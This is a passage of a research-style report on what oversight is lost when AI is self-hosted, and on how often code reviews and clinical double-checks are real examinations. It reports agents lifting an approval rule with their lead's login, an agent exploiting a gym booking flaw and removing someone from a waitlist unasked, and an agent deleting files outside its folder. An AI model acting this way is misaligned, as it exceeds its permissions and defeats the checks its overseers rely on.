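Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has one last chance to check the model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI measured its new model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights. If another problem turns up, Moonshot can change the version in its own apps, but it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can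 also remove the safeguards built into open-weight models.

### Filters and logs the operator controls

An operator can replace some of the missing checks, for example by installing a local safety filter. This is a program, sometimes a second AI model, that examines each request or action and blocks the ones its rules forbid. Maya could install one that refuses any command to delete records from her live database. If her agent misreads an instruction and tries to delete some, the filter blocks the command, and a log on the same computer helps her work out what happened. Both tools are useful against accidents because Maya wants them to work.

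Maya can switch off the filter and edit the log, so neither can restrain her, and the same is true of any check she sets up alone. Her agent may be able to do the same if it runs under her account, as the agents at Bashi AI did when they lifted the approval rule with their technical lead's login. She can prevent that by keeping the filter and the log under a separate account that the agent cannot use. She will still have the password to that account, so the log is good evidence for other people only if someone else receives a copy before she can change it.

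Some agent software warns its operator about unsafe settings, but the operator has to act on the warning. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarizes one user's test of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, running on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its assigned folder, although it refused one request to create a file elsewhere. OpenClaw's security audit had warned that sandboxing, which confines an agent to one part of the computer, was off. A single informal test cannot show how common this is. The user was also trying to find failures, but someone who overlooked the same warning would have had no more protection.

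### What scans of public servers show

Most measurements of self-hosting come from researchers who scan the internet for Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models. Ollama has no built-in password check. An ordinary installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but changing one setting can open it to the internet. Following the standard instructions for running it in Docker, a system for packaging software, can do the same. Strangers can then use the model, delete it or install others.

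For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for exposed servers every day for a year from February 2025. The daily count rose from 10,473 to 16,059. Over the year they found 152,137 different internet addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day. SentinelLABS, working with the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 hosts in 293 days. Censys' *Ollama Drama* reports 21,100 on a single day, more than Xu and colleagues found on their busiest day, so the counts depend a good deal on the method.

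Xu and colleagues also looked at how often operators fix known security flaws in their servers. For each of five flaws, they took the addresses running a version older than the fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded. Between 30% and 65% had disappeared, so roughly a third or more were still running an old version. Some owners may have upgraded and moved to a new address, in which case the true upgrade rates would be higher. But the most common version over the year dated from 2024 and was one release before the fix for a flaw that could let attackers run their own code. Customers of a hosted service do not have to install such fixes themselves.

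About 48% of the exposed hosts in SentinelLABS's scan advertised tool calling, which lets a model run programs or use other services as well as chat. At least 201 hosts, about 0.1% of the total, openly ran without safety guardrails. The true number may be higher, because SentinelLABS could read only the settings that hosts made public.

A scan of this kind misses servers behind a firewall, a home router or a password, as well as those that use other software. The servers it misses are probably better run, so exposed servers are a poor sample of self-hosting. Researchers also cannot tell from outside how many people run a server, what they use it for, or whether anybody reads its logs, so nobody knows how many people run a model without a second person watching.

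### The agent that booked a gym class

*AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) reports that an Australian named Andrew, who works for an AI company, asked an OpenClaw agent to get him into a popular morning class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the software was supposed to allow. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had not asked it to do.

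Andrew's agent used Anthropic's Claude, a hosted model, so it was subject to a provider's rules and monitoring. Those checks did not prevent either action, perhaps because an early booking looks much like any other. But if Andrew had used a local model, no provider could have investigated afterwards or suspended the account, and the only records outside his control would have been the gym's.

### How far behind open models are

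The loss of a provider's checks matters more as open-weight models become more capable. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the best open-weight models on 3 December 2026 with the best closed models available to the public. The top open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average gap at four months for the period from January to May 2026.

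Open-weight models are further behind at hacking. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in earlier internal tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months.

These figures describe the best downloadable models, which few people can run at home. Kimi K3, the base for K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even at four bits per parameter. The most common models on the servers that SentinelLABS scanned had 8 to 14 billion parameters, which would need only 4 to 7 gigabytes at the same precision. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card caught up with the best closed models within a year. Maya can therefore run a somewhat dated model at home, or rent hardware for a nearly current one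 and accept that another company controls the machine.

### What EU law exempts

The exemptions in the EU's AI Act depend mainly on what people use a system for and how its developer releases it, not on whose computer runs it. Article 2(10), in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, frees individuals from a deployer's duties when they use AI for a "purely personal non-professional activity". If Andrew had lived in the EU, his gym booking would probably have qualified, whether his model was hosted or local. The European Commission's *Recital 13* says an AI system may affect people other than its deployer, but the exemption has no exception for harm to them. Other laws, such as those against hacking, can still apply. Maya is a deployer because she runs a business, even if the model is on a computer in her bedroom.

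The Act also exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses, unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to its transparency rules, which cover chatbots and some AI-generated content. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) describes this exemption as surprisingly limited. Ana's firm could not avoid its duties by publishing its hiring tool's code.

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers who release such a model under a free and open-source license may be exempt from writing technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Licenses that forbid commercial use do not qualify for the exemption, so many open-weight models may fall outside it. The exemption also does not cover models with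 "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Self-hosters can retrain a model as well as run it, and a large enough change legally makes them its provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) limit this to changes that significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

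Few people will come close to meeting this test. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data, so for a given model the test depends mostly on how much data the modifier uses. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion words or word fragments, a modifier would have to train it on more than 5 trillion. Someone who adapts it with 10 million would need over 500,000 times as much data.

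Modifiers who do not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10²⁵ operations if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. Above the threshold, a modifier's duties normally cover only the modification. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission expects the modifier to take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

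The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. The threshold makes sense for deciding who should document new training data, but it is a poorer guide to safety, because the computing power used to modify a model does not indicate whether the change made it more dangerous.

Different rules determine who is the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the finished product rather than the model inside it. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, people become the provider if they put their own name on such a system, modify it substantially, or change another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A change of purpose counts regardless of computing power. If Maya set up a general-purpose chatbot to decide which applicants a music college admits, she would become the provider of a high-risk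 system even if she left the model's parameters unchanged. It is less clear what counts as a substantial modification, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Office was still working on guidelines in June 2026.

### Reasons to self-host anyway

Privacy is a good reason for Maya to run her own model. A provider's logs may contain her customers' data, including names and phone numbers. With a local model, she can keep that data on her own machine, but no outside party will have logs that could help establish what her agent did.

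Publishing a model's weights also makes the model easier for outsiders to examine. When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Maier pointed out that nobody outside the company could check the model's benchmark results until the weights came out. CAISI, a US government center for AI standards and testing, assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Such tests measure the model Maya is using, but not how well she uses it.

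Self-hosters can also keep working if a vendor raises its prices, withdraws a model or closes their account. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a hub where developers share open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that defenses that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, also quoted there, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

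### Checkpoints outside the operator's control

A self-hosted agent still depends partly on other companies. Maya will usually get the model from a hub such as Hugging Face, which can refuse to host a model or take it down. The hub can also verify users' identities, which the Commission accepts as compatible with an open-source release if the checks do not discriminate unfairly. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the model's provider is the developer who uploads it, not the hub. Once Maya has a copy, the hub cannot take it back.

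If she rents the hardware, the hosting company can shut down her server or cut off its network access. SentinelLABS notes that these powers often do not exist for a model running in somebody's home. Ten hosting companies accounted for 46.69% of the observations by Xu and colleagues, who suggest that such companies look for exposed servers and warn their customers. A hosting company can find an exposed server without knowing what the model on it is doing.

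Payment companies and other connected services are better placed to judge an agent's actions, because they receive the request whichever model produced it. A bank can decline a payment or ask the account holder to confirm it. A booking system can reject a reservation made too early and keep its own record of the attempt. These checks are only as good as the service's software, as the gym found out, and they cover only what the agent does through that service. If Maya keeps her database and runs the model on her own computer, her agent can delete the teachers' accounts without any other company receiving a request.

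## Code review: how often an approval reflects a real examination

If Maya self-hosts, she has neither a colleague nor a provider to check her work. A fair estimate of what she is missing should be based on how colleagues usually review code, not on an ideal reviewer who reads every line. In real teams, reviewers approve some changes without an examination that could have led them to refuse. It is hard to say how many, because GitHub records that someone approved a change but not what they read.

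### Code review before coding agents

When Bacchelli and Bird studied code review at Microsoft in 2013, people there said they did it mainly to find defects. Farrag recounts in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) that, in practice, the reviews spread knowledge of the code, kept the team aware of each other's work and produced alternative solutions. Reviewers' main difficulty was understanding the change.

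Google requires a review of nearly every change. Sadowski and colleagues found in a 2018 study that fewer than a quarter of these changes had more than one reviewer. Half of the changes altered 24 lines or fewer, which probably helped reviewers keep up. Manji's example of a typical change by Bashi AI's agents was almost 40 times that length.

Code review is less certain to improve software than most programmers assume. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied four releases of three large open-source programs. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each part of a program in the six months after its release, and allowed for the part's size, complexity and history. They estimated that parts where many changes had skipped review had up to two extra defects, and parts where reviewers had discussed the changes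 little had up to five. The share of changes reviewed made a significant difference in only two of the four releases. They suggested that an approval without any discussion probably adds little.

Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated the analysis on some of the same data and on Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review depended heavily on which other variables were included, and models that left review out predicted defects just as well. Changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, which may explain part of the original result. The same measures of review showed no relationship with defects in software from Sony Mobile. Review may still prevent defects, but these statistics are too unreliable to show how many.

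### Tests with known flaws

A more direct test is to give reviewers code with known flaws and count how many they find. In 2013, Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known security flaws. None of them found all seven, and the more experienced developers did not necessarily do better.

In a 2022 experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to spot a vulnerability. Giving them a checklist as well made no significant further difference. A developer working alone can try the same approach with little effort by rereading a change with one specific danger in mind, although the participants were reading other people's code and had no stake in its being right.

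*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which Singh and colleagues tested whether reviewers are more careful with code they believe an AI wrote. They asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed revision labeled as the work of either a person or an AI. The label made no clear difference, but developers were more likely to accept an incorrect revision when the code was more complex.

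### How people review agents' pull requests

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had written for fairly popular GitHub projects. Of these, 20,621 (61.4%) had no recorded review, and another 7,625 had been reviewed only by AI agents. A person visibly took part in the remaining 5,350, about 16%.

These figures reflect the projects as much as the agents. Duma and colleagues also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, where reviews were much more common.

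| In the same projects | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Number examined | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Any recorded review | 71% | 65% |
| A person visibly took part | 30% | 31% |
| Only people reviewed it (share of reviewed) | 8% | 25% |
| Only AI agents reviewed it (share of reviewed) | 58% | 53% |

People took part in reviewing fewer than half of the pull requests, at about the same rate whether an agent or a person had written the change. About 26% of their comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on people's pull requests. Such an instruction can be a sensible response to a problem, but it does not show that the person examined the rest of the change.

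A project's maintainer can read an entire change and merge it without writing a word. Duma and colleagues could not detect this, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved it. The 61% is therefore best read as the share of pull requests with no visible discussion. The share that nobody examined could be much lower. It could also be higher in projects where people comment without reading, since the category for human feedback included remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

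Large organizations seem to do better. The 2026 paper *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined 2,135 open-source projects from 224 organizations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counted only formal reviews by someone other than the author of the change. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI use had such a review, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for changes with a trace. That gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few prolific people account for most of it. Among developers who run fleets of agents, the rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

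*On Autopilot?* (2026) analyzed open-source projects and found that most pull requests people had made with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers who owned little of a project's code had these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people had made changes without AI, core members got faster approval and less scrutiny.

### Who starts a change and who merges it

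Merging is the last point at which a person can refuse a change. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, reconstructed the histories of 29,585 pull requests involving five coding tools, mostly from mid-2025. They recorded who made the first contribution to each and who merged it.

Agents started at least 96% of the pull requests made with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while people started more than 95% of those made with OpenAI's tools and Claude Code. People did almost all the merging in both groups. Automated accounts merged only 54 pull requests (0.24% of those merged), and a person had already completed a review of 33 of them.

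Chung and Hassan identified people by their accounts, so their method would count an agent as a person if it merged changes through a developer's login, as agents did at Bashi AI. Their categories also do not separate people who merged a colleague's change from people who merged their own. If a lone developer asked an agent for a feature and merged the result, Chung and Hassan would correctly count this as human control over an agent's work, even though no second person was involved.

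How often changes went through review varied widely by tool. About 77% of the pull requests made with OpenAI's tools finished without a recorded review, while 90% of Copilot's entered the review stage. But a pull request entered that stage as soon as anyone requested a review, even if no person then did one. When Chung and Hassan looked only at 34 projects that used both kinds of tool, part of the difference reversed, so the projects' own rules probably explain some of the difference.

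### What happened at one company

Surveys of public projects don't show how review changes when a company starts to depend on agents. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output with AI within a year. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

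Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by shifting reviews to AI. The share of changes that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

Human reviewers also left written comments on a smaller share of the changes they reviewed, down from about 44% to 31%. Among all changes, the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, and nearly all of the extra reviews were approvals without comment.

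AI-written changes got no less attention from reviewers than other changes by the same author in the same month. They were about as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments. Reviewers seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more code.

A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, so these figures give only a range for what colleagues contributed. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that authors leave 30 of every 100 faults for a reviewer to find, and that a colleague who really reads a change finds 70% of those. Suppose also that faults are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed changes.

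| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faults stopped if every silent approval was a rubber stamp | 8 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Faults stopped if every silent approval followed a full reading | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 |

A colleague who read everything would stop 21. By this estimate, a lone developer in 2026 has 4 to 14 fewer stopped than a developer at this company. That gap is smaller than the written rules of code review imply. The 70% is also on the high side, because reviewers missed many flaws in the experiments.

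Unusually, the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had set a public target for output. Late in the study, it also began to approve some changes automatically. Other firms may have kept more of their human review, or may have had less to begin with.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers describe themselves as much stricter than they appear in these records. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Each respondent answered the same questions about changes written by people and changes written mainly by AI.

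| What respondents said | People's changes | AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Would block a change while part of it remained uncertain | 19% | 44% |
| Would approve it and note the uncertainty | 20% | 6% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through all the critical cases | 29% | 55% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behavior | 41% | 24% |
| Run or inspect tests to check complicated logic | 52% | 65% |

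Rahman and colleagues present these answers as stated intentions, not observed behavior. People may overstate how careful they are, and the question about uncertainty encouraged them to picture one doubtful change instead of the thirtieth change they reviewed that week. The researchers also found some respondents through review comments on public projects, which would tend to miss people who approve without commenting.

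The answers still show what experienced reviewers think an approval should be based on. When an AI had written the change, more of them would run or inspect the tests, but they were less willing to accept passing tests as sufficient proof. These findings are consistent because an agent that misunderstands a request can write tests based on the same misunderstanding.

Many reviewers now get help from AI before they form their own view. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed said they used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. Such a review is closer to a primed check, made after seeing someone else's result, than to an independent check of the original evidence. Between 39% and 46% also used AI to draft review comments that they then edited or checked, so a written comment is now weaker evidence that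 a person worked out what was wrong.

### How to expose rubber-stamping

Approval speed is a 
poor measure of how carefully a change was examined, because the time GitHub records between a request and an approval is mostly waiting. A reviewer may leave a change for three hours and then glance at it for 30 seconds, or may approve it the moment the pull request opens after going through it with the author on a call. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look the same in the history. Speed is informative only at the extreme, such as when someone approves 900 lines in 20 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have read them.

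Speed can be even more misleading when measured across a whole team. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes took more than 66 hours to merge at the worst point in 2025. This figure fell in early 2026 because more changes were merged without a written review comment, not because reviewers had become faster. For changes that did receive a written comment, the figure was still about 73 hours, compared with 63 before the surge.

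Planted errors, like the strong CVs that Ben could hide among the rejected ones, are a better test of attention. Even a few can distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones. Suppose a careful reviewer catches 70% of errors, while one who reads only a fifth of the changes catches 14%. If a team plants ten errors over a few months and passes each reviewer who catches at least four, the careful reviewer has about a 1% chance of failing and the careless one about a 4% chance of passing.

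The team has to make sure that no planted fault reaches customers. The faults also have to be realistic, because if they are easier to spot than real mistakes, reviewers will seem more careful than they are. Reviewers should know that faults are planted but not when, which also gives them a reason to keep reading the code.

Refusal rates require no preparation but are harder to interpret. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li et al., 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers had made without it. Projects accepted 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Maintainers were evidently able to refuse, but they usually did so for reasons related to the project, such as someone having a better solution or the change being too big, and less often because of faults in the code.

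Counting only outright refusals also understates what reviewers do. Of the Claude Code pull requests that projects merged, 45.1% changed between submission and merging, most often to fix bugs. A useful measure would therefore include requests for changes. It would also compare reviewers with one another, since a low rate is hard to interpret on its own. If a team assigns changes at random and most reviewers send back one in ten, a reviewer with that same rate would have about a 0.5% chance of sending back none of 50.

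Developers often revert a change that causes trouble, restoring the code as it was before. If rubber-stamping let in many more serious faults, reverts should become more common. At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly as human review declined, and pull request authors were no more likely than expected to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix.

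This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and it raises the possibility that the lost reviews had not been catching much. But reverts are an imprecise measure. Many faults go unnoticed for months, or developers fix them in a later change without a revert, and code that becomes harder to maintain may never appear in the figures. A rise in routine changes can also lower the percentage while the number of bad changes grows. Each developer's reverts did increase, though more slowly than their output.

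A planted-error score has the advantage of not depending on the quality of the team's code. The other measures are most useful for deciding where to look more closely, such as at a reviewer who never asks for changes and whose approved changes often have to be fixed later.

### Looking beyond the change

Other reviewers, like the two engineers at Bashi AI, seem to value testing a change against something outside its text. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by time spent. When the author was an AI, running the code moved up the ranking more than any other activity, and reading the description of the change moved down by about as much. Among the 158 people who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, the most common concern, raised by about 41%, was that the AI did not know enough about the project or its field.

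Reviewers sometimes supply this knowledge in their comments. In one project that Farrag examined, an agent had written instructions that featured a basic function, and a reviewer pointed out that people more often used a different one for large batches. The second function was in a file the agent had not touched. Farrag used an automatic method to check 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that 6.5% named an existing part of the project outside the change. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many references. Such comments were more common in larger projects, whether an agent or a person had written the change.

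A colleague can contribute such knowledge because they have worked on different parts of the project or talked to different customers. Maya cannot get it from rereading her own code, but she can compare a change with evidence that neither she nor her agent wrote. She could run the code that deletes inactive accounts on a copy of her database, then check the remaining accounts against her payment company's list of subscribers. Even if every test had passed, the teachers who pay by the year would be on the list but missing from the database.

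## Clinical sign-off: what second checks and signatures catch

Hospitals offer better evidence about second checks than software projects do. Many require two nurses to check a drug before a patient receives it, and researchers have watched and recorded how nurses do these checks.

### Two ways to check the same syringe

Suppose a child who weighs 12 kg needs 15 mg of paracetamol per kilogram, which is 180 mg. The liquid contains 24 mg per milliliter, so the correct dose is 7.5 ml. The first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg and draws up 13 ml. If she holds out the syringe and says "paracetamol, 13 ml", her colleague will probably see 13 ml of paracetamol and agree. This check is primed because the colleague heard the answer first. In an independent check, the colleague reads the prescription and the weight, works out 7.5 ml, and only then looks at the syringe.

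Either way, two signatures go on the chart. But the primed check mostly tests whether the syringe matches what the first nurse said, so it can catch a measuring error but miss a calculation error. In the joint-miss formula, priming raises the correlation between the two nurses' misses.

### What observers saw on children's wards

Westbrook and colleagues measured how often nurses check independently and whether double-checking is associated with fewer errors. Over 22 weeks in 2016, their observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital in Sydney as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. The observers recorded each drug, dose and check without seeing the patient's chart. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared these records with the charts. Any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy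 counted as an error, except for differences in timing.

Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. It barred nurses from sharing details of the drug beforehand and included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

| Type of check where policy required an independent one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

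An auditor who counted signatures would have put compliance at over 90%. By the policy's own definition, it was 1%.

In a study by Westbrook and colleagues, nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. After adjusting for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers estimated that the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the plausible range ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses went without a complete check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, which adds up to about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

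Results were better for checks that nurses chose to make. The policy left double-checking optional for 1,577 doses, mostly of lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, and nurses asked for a check on 416 of them. The error rate was 29 per 100 doses with a check and 37 without, a statistically significant difference. Only seven of the 416 checks were independent, so this is some evidence that even primed checks can help. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check. A nurse who asks because she is unsure of a dose may well listen to the answer more carefully than one who needs a signature. But the checks weren't randomly assigned, and the nurses who asked may have been more careful to begin with.

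Whether independent checks prevent errors remained an open question, because the observers saw only 43 of them in the whole study.

Other research is inconclusive. In their systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies and judged three to be of good quality. One of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. None of the 13 examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, so it is unclear which kind most of the studies measured.

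One small experiment suggests that a second nurse helps a little. Douglass and colleagues randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to double-check or single-check in a simulation with planted errors. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs identified the errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs. With so few pairs, chance could explain the difference, and most pairs in both groups missed the errors. In some double-checking pairs, the first nurse raised a correct concern and the second wrongly reassured her. Formulas that combine two checkers' miss rates don't account for this.

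### How a two-signature rule becomes a primed check

The Sydney policy was clear, so vague rules do not explain why nurses primed one another. Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues (2024) looked for reasons in *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*. Sutherland, a pharmacist, spent 230 hours watching people work on three children's wards in the north of England. Most medicines there required an independent second check, but very few of these checks took place. One nurse explained that a colleague shows you the bottle, says "that's paracetamol, I want 3ml", and you answer yes or no.

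Nurses used primed checks because the wards had too few people and too little time to do anything else. The rule required two registered nurses to sign for a medicine, and a primed check was the quickest way to get the second signature. Some nurses also thought an independent check was pointless for a familiar drug and a familiar patient. One had given the same dose for three shifts and reasoned that if it was right on Wednesday, it was still right today. That is usually true, but if Wednesday's dose was wrong, the nurse would repeat the mistake.

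Managers did not necessarily want to give up a rule that nobody followed. When a nurse responsible for medication safety asked the children's service whether it wanted to drop the second check for oral medicines, it immediately said no. Sutherland and colleagues report that staff suspected the policy served the organization's need for control more than any concern of the nurses who carried it out.

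*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses were less likely to double-check when they were busy, interrupted, or had no second nurse available. In a British survey of 48 nurses, 65% said the lack of a second nurse was an obstacle and 85% blamed interruptions. Rank also mattered, because junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones.

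Nurses also tended to skip independently calculating the dose, the step where a second person is most likely to find an error. In a British observational study that Zhao and colleagues include, nurses completed 11 of 15 checking steps at least 90% of the time, but they did this calculation in fewer than a third of cases. It takes longer than steps such as reading a label aloud. Reminders, training and barcode systems have improved compliance in some hospitals, but the evaluations are few and inconsistent, and in many of them a signature counts as a check.

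In training exercises, two people may check very little even when they know that assessors are watching. Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025), in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, asked 86 pairs of staff at a Swiss hospital to prepare morphine for a mannequin in a room with four planted errors. Depending on the error, 55% to 63% of pairs found it. About four pairs in ten did not notice that the name on the patient's wristband differed from the one in the medical record. The typical pair completed one of the seven parts of a proper double-check, most often the dose. Nobody worked alone for comparison, so the exercise did not measure how much the second person added.

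### One doctor and an AI draft

An AI's draft primes the clinician who checks and signs it, because the clinician reads it before forming a view. Similarly, the engineer at Bashi AI reads an agent's findings before deciding what to post.

To test which errors doctors catch, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages in a simulation, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious faults: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a child's diabetic emergency mistaken for a stomach bug.

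Each of the four errors got past at least 65% of the 20 doctors, and only one doctor corrected all four. Five noticed the diabetic emergency. Yet 90% said they trusted the AI, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

At least 13 of the doctors missed the error in each faulty draft, including seven to nine (35% to 45%) who sent it without changing a word. At least four others therefore edited each draft but left the error in. An edit doesn't prove that a doctor examined the draft's medical content.

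The experiment was limited to 20 people and fictitious patients, and it does not show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made in replies they wrote themselves. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have led the doctors to pay less attention. If so, a more reliable AI's remaining errors could be harder to catch.

### Drafts that clinicians ignore

Doctors in a live clinic can ignore the AI's draft and write their own reply, which Biro's participants could not easily do. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), Mandal and colleagues analyzed audit logs, the automatic records of what each user does in a medical records system, for 75 healthcare staff at a large New York health system. Staff started from the AI's draft only 19.4% of the time. An earlier pilot, reported in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated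 Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, found almost the same figure, 20%. Nearly all the drafts in such pilots needed editing before they could be sent, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*.

At these rates, clinicians don't appear to be rubber-stamping drafts, and using fewer of them lowers the risk. Suppose 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If clinicians use 19.4% of them and miss the error in 65% of those, about 126 reach patients, compared with 650 if clinicians had to use every draft. The real number might be lower, because a clinician is presumably more likely to discard a draft that looks wrong.

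But clinicians can ignore a draft without checking it. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* mentions two possible reasons for ignoring drafts, which are a poor fit with how clinicians work and the effort of reading a constant stream of AI text. The system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that never received one. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the team improved its instructions to the AI, and staff preferred short, informative drafts. Using a draft cut the median response time only from 355 seconds to 331. If future drafts read better and save more time, clinicians will probably use more of them, which will make it more important that they read them carefully.

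### Notes of a visit the doctor attended

AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. The doctor reviewing the draft has a better chance of catching errors, because they were in the room and can compare it with their memory of the conversation.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot in California in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. In 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%), the doctors found an error that could have caused serious harm if it had stayed in the record. One draft wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 would have contained such an error. The doctors could report only what they noticed, so the true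 rate may be higher.

The scribe's vendor measured how much the doctors changed in 960 of the notes. The doctors left 14.9% unedited and typically changed 9% of the words. They found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so even a careful reader could have left far more than 15% unedited.

The amount of editing is also a poor guide to what the doctors were looking for. Individual doctors in the pilot changed between 2% and 69% of the words on average. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, clinicians said they often edited to make a note sound professional or to cut padding. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* counted 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements in 200 notes, but such a count doesn't distinguish correcting a dose from tidying a sentence.

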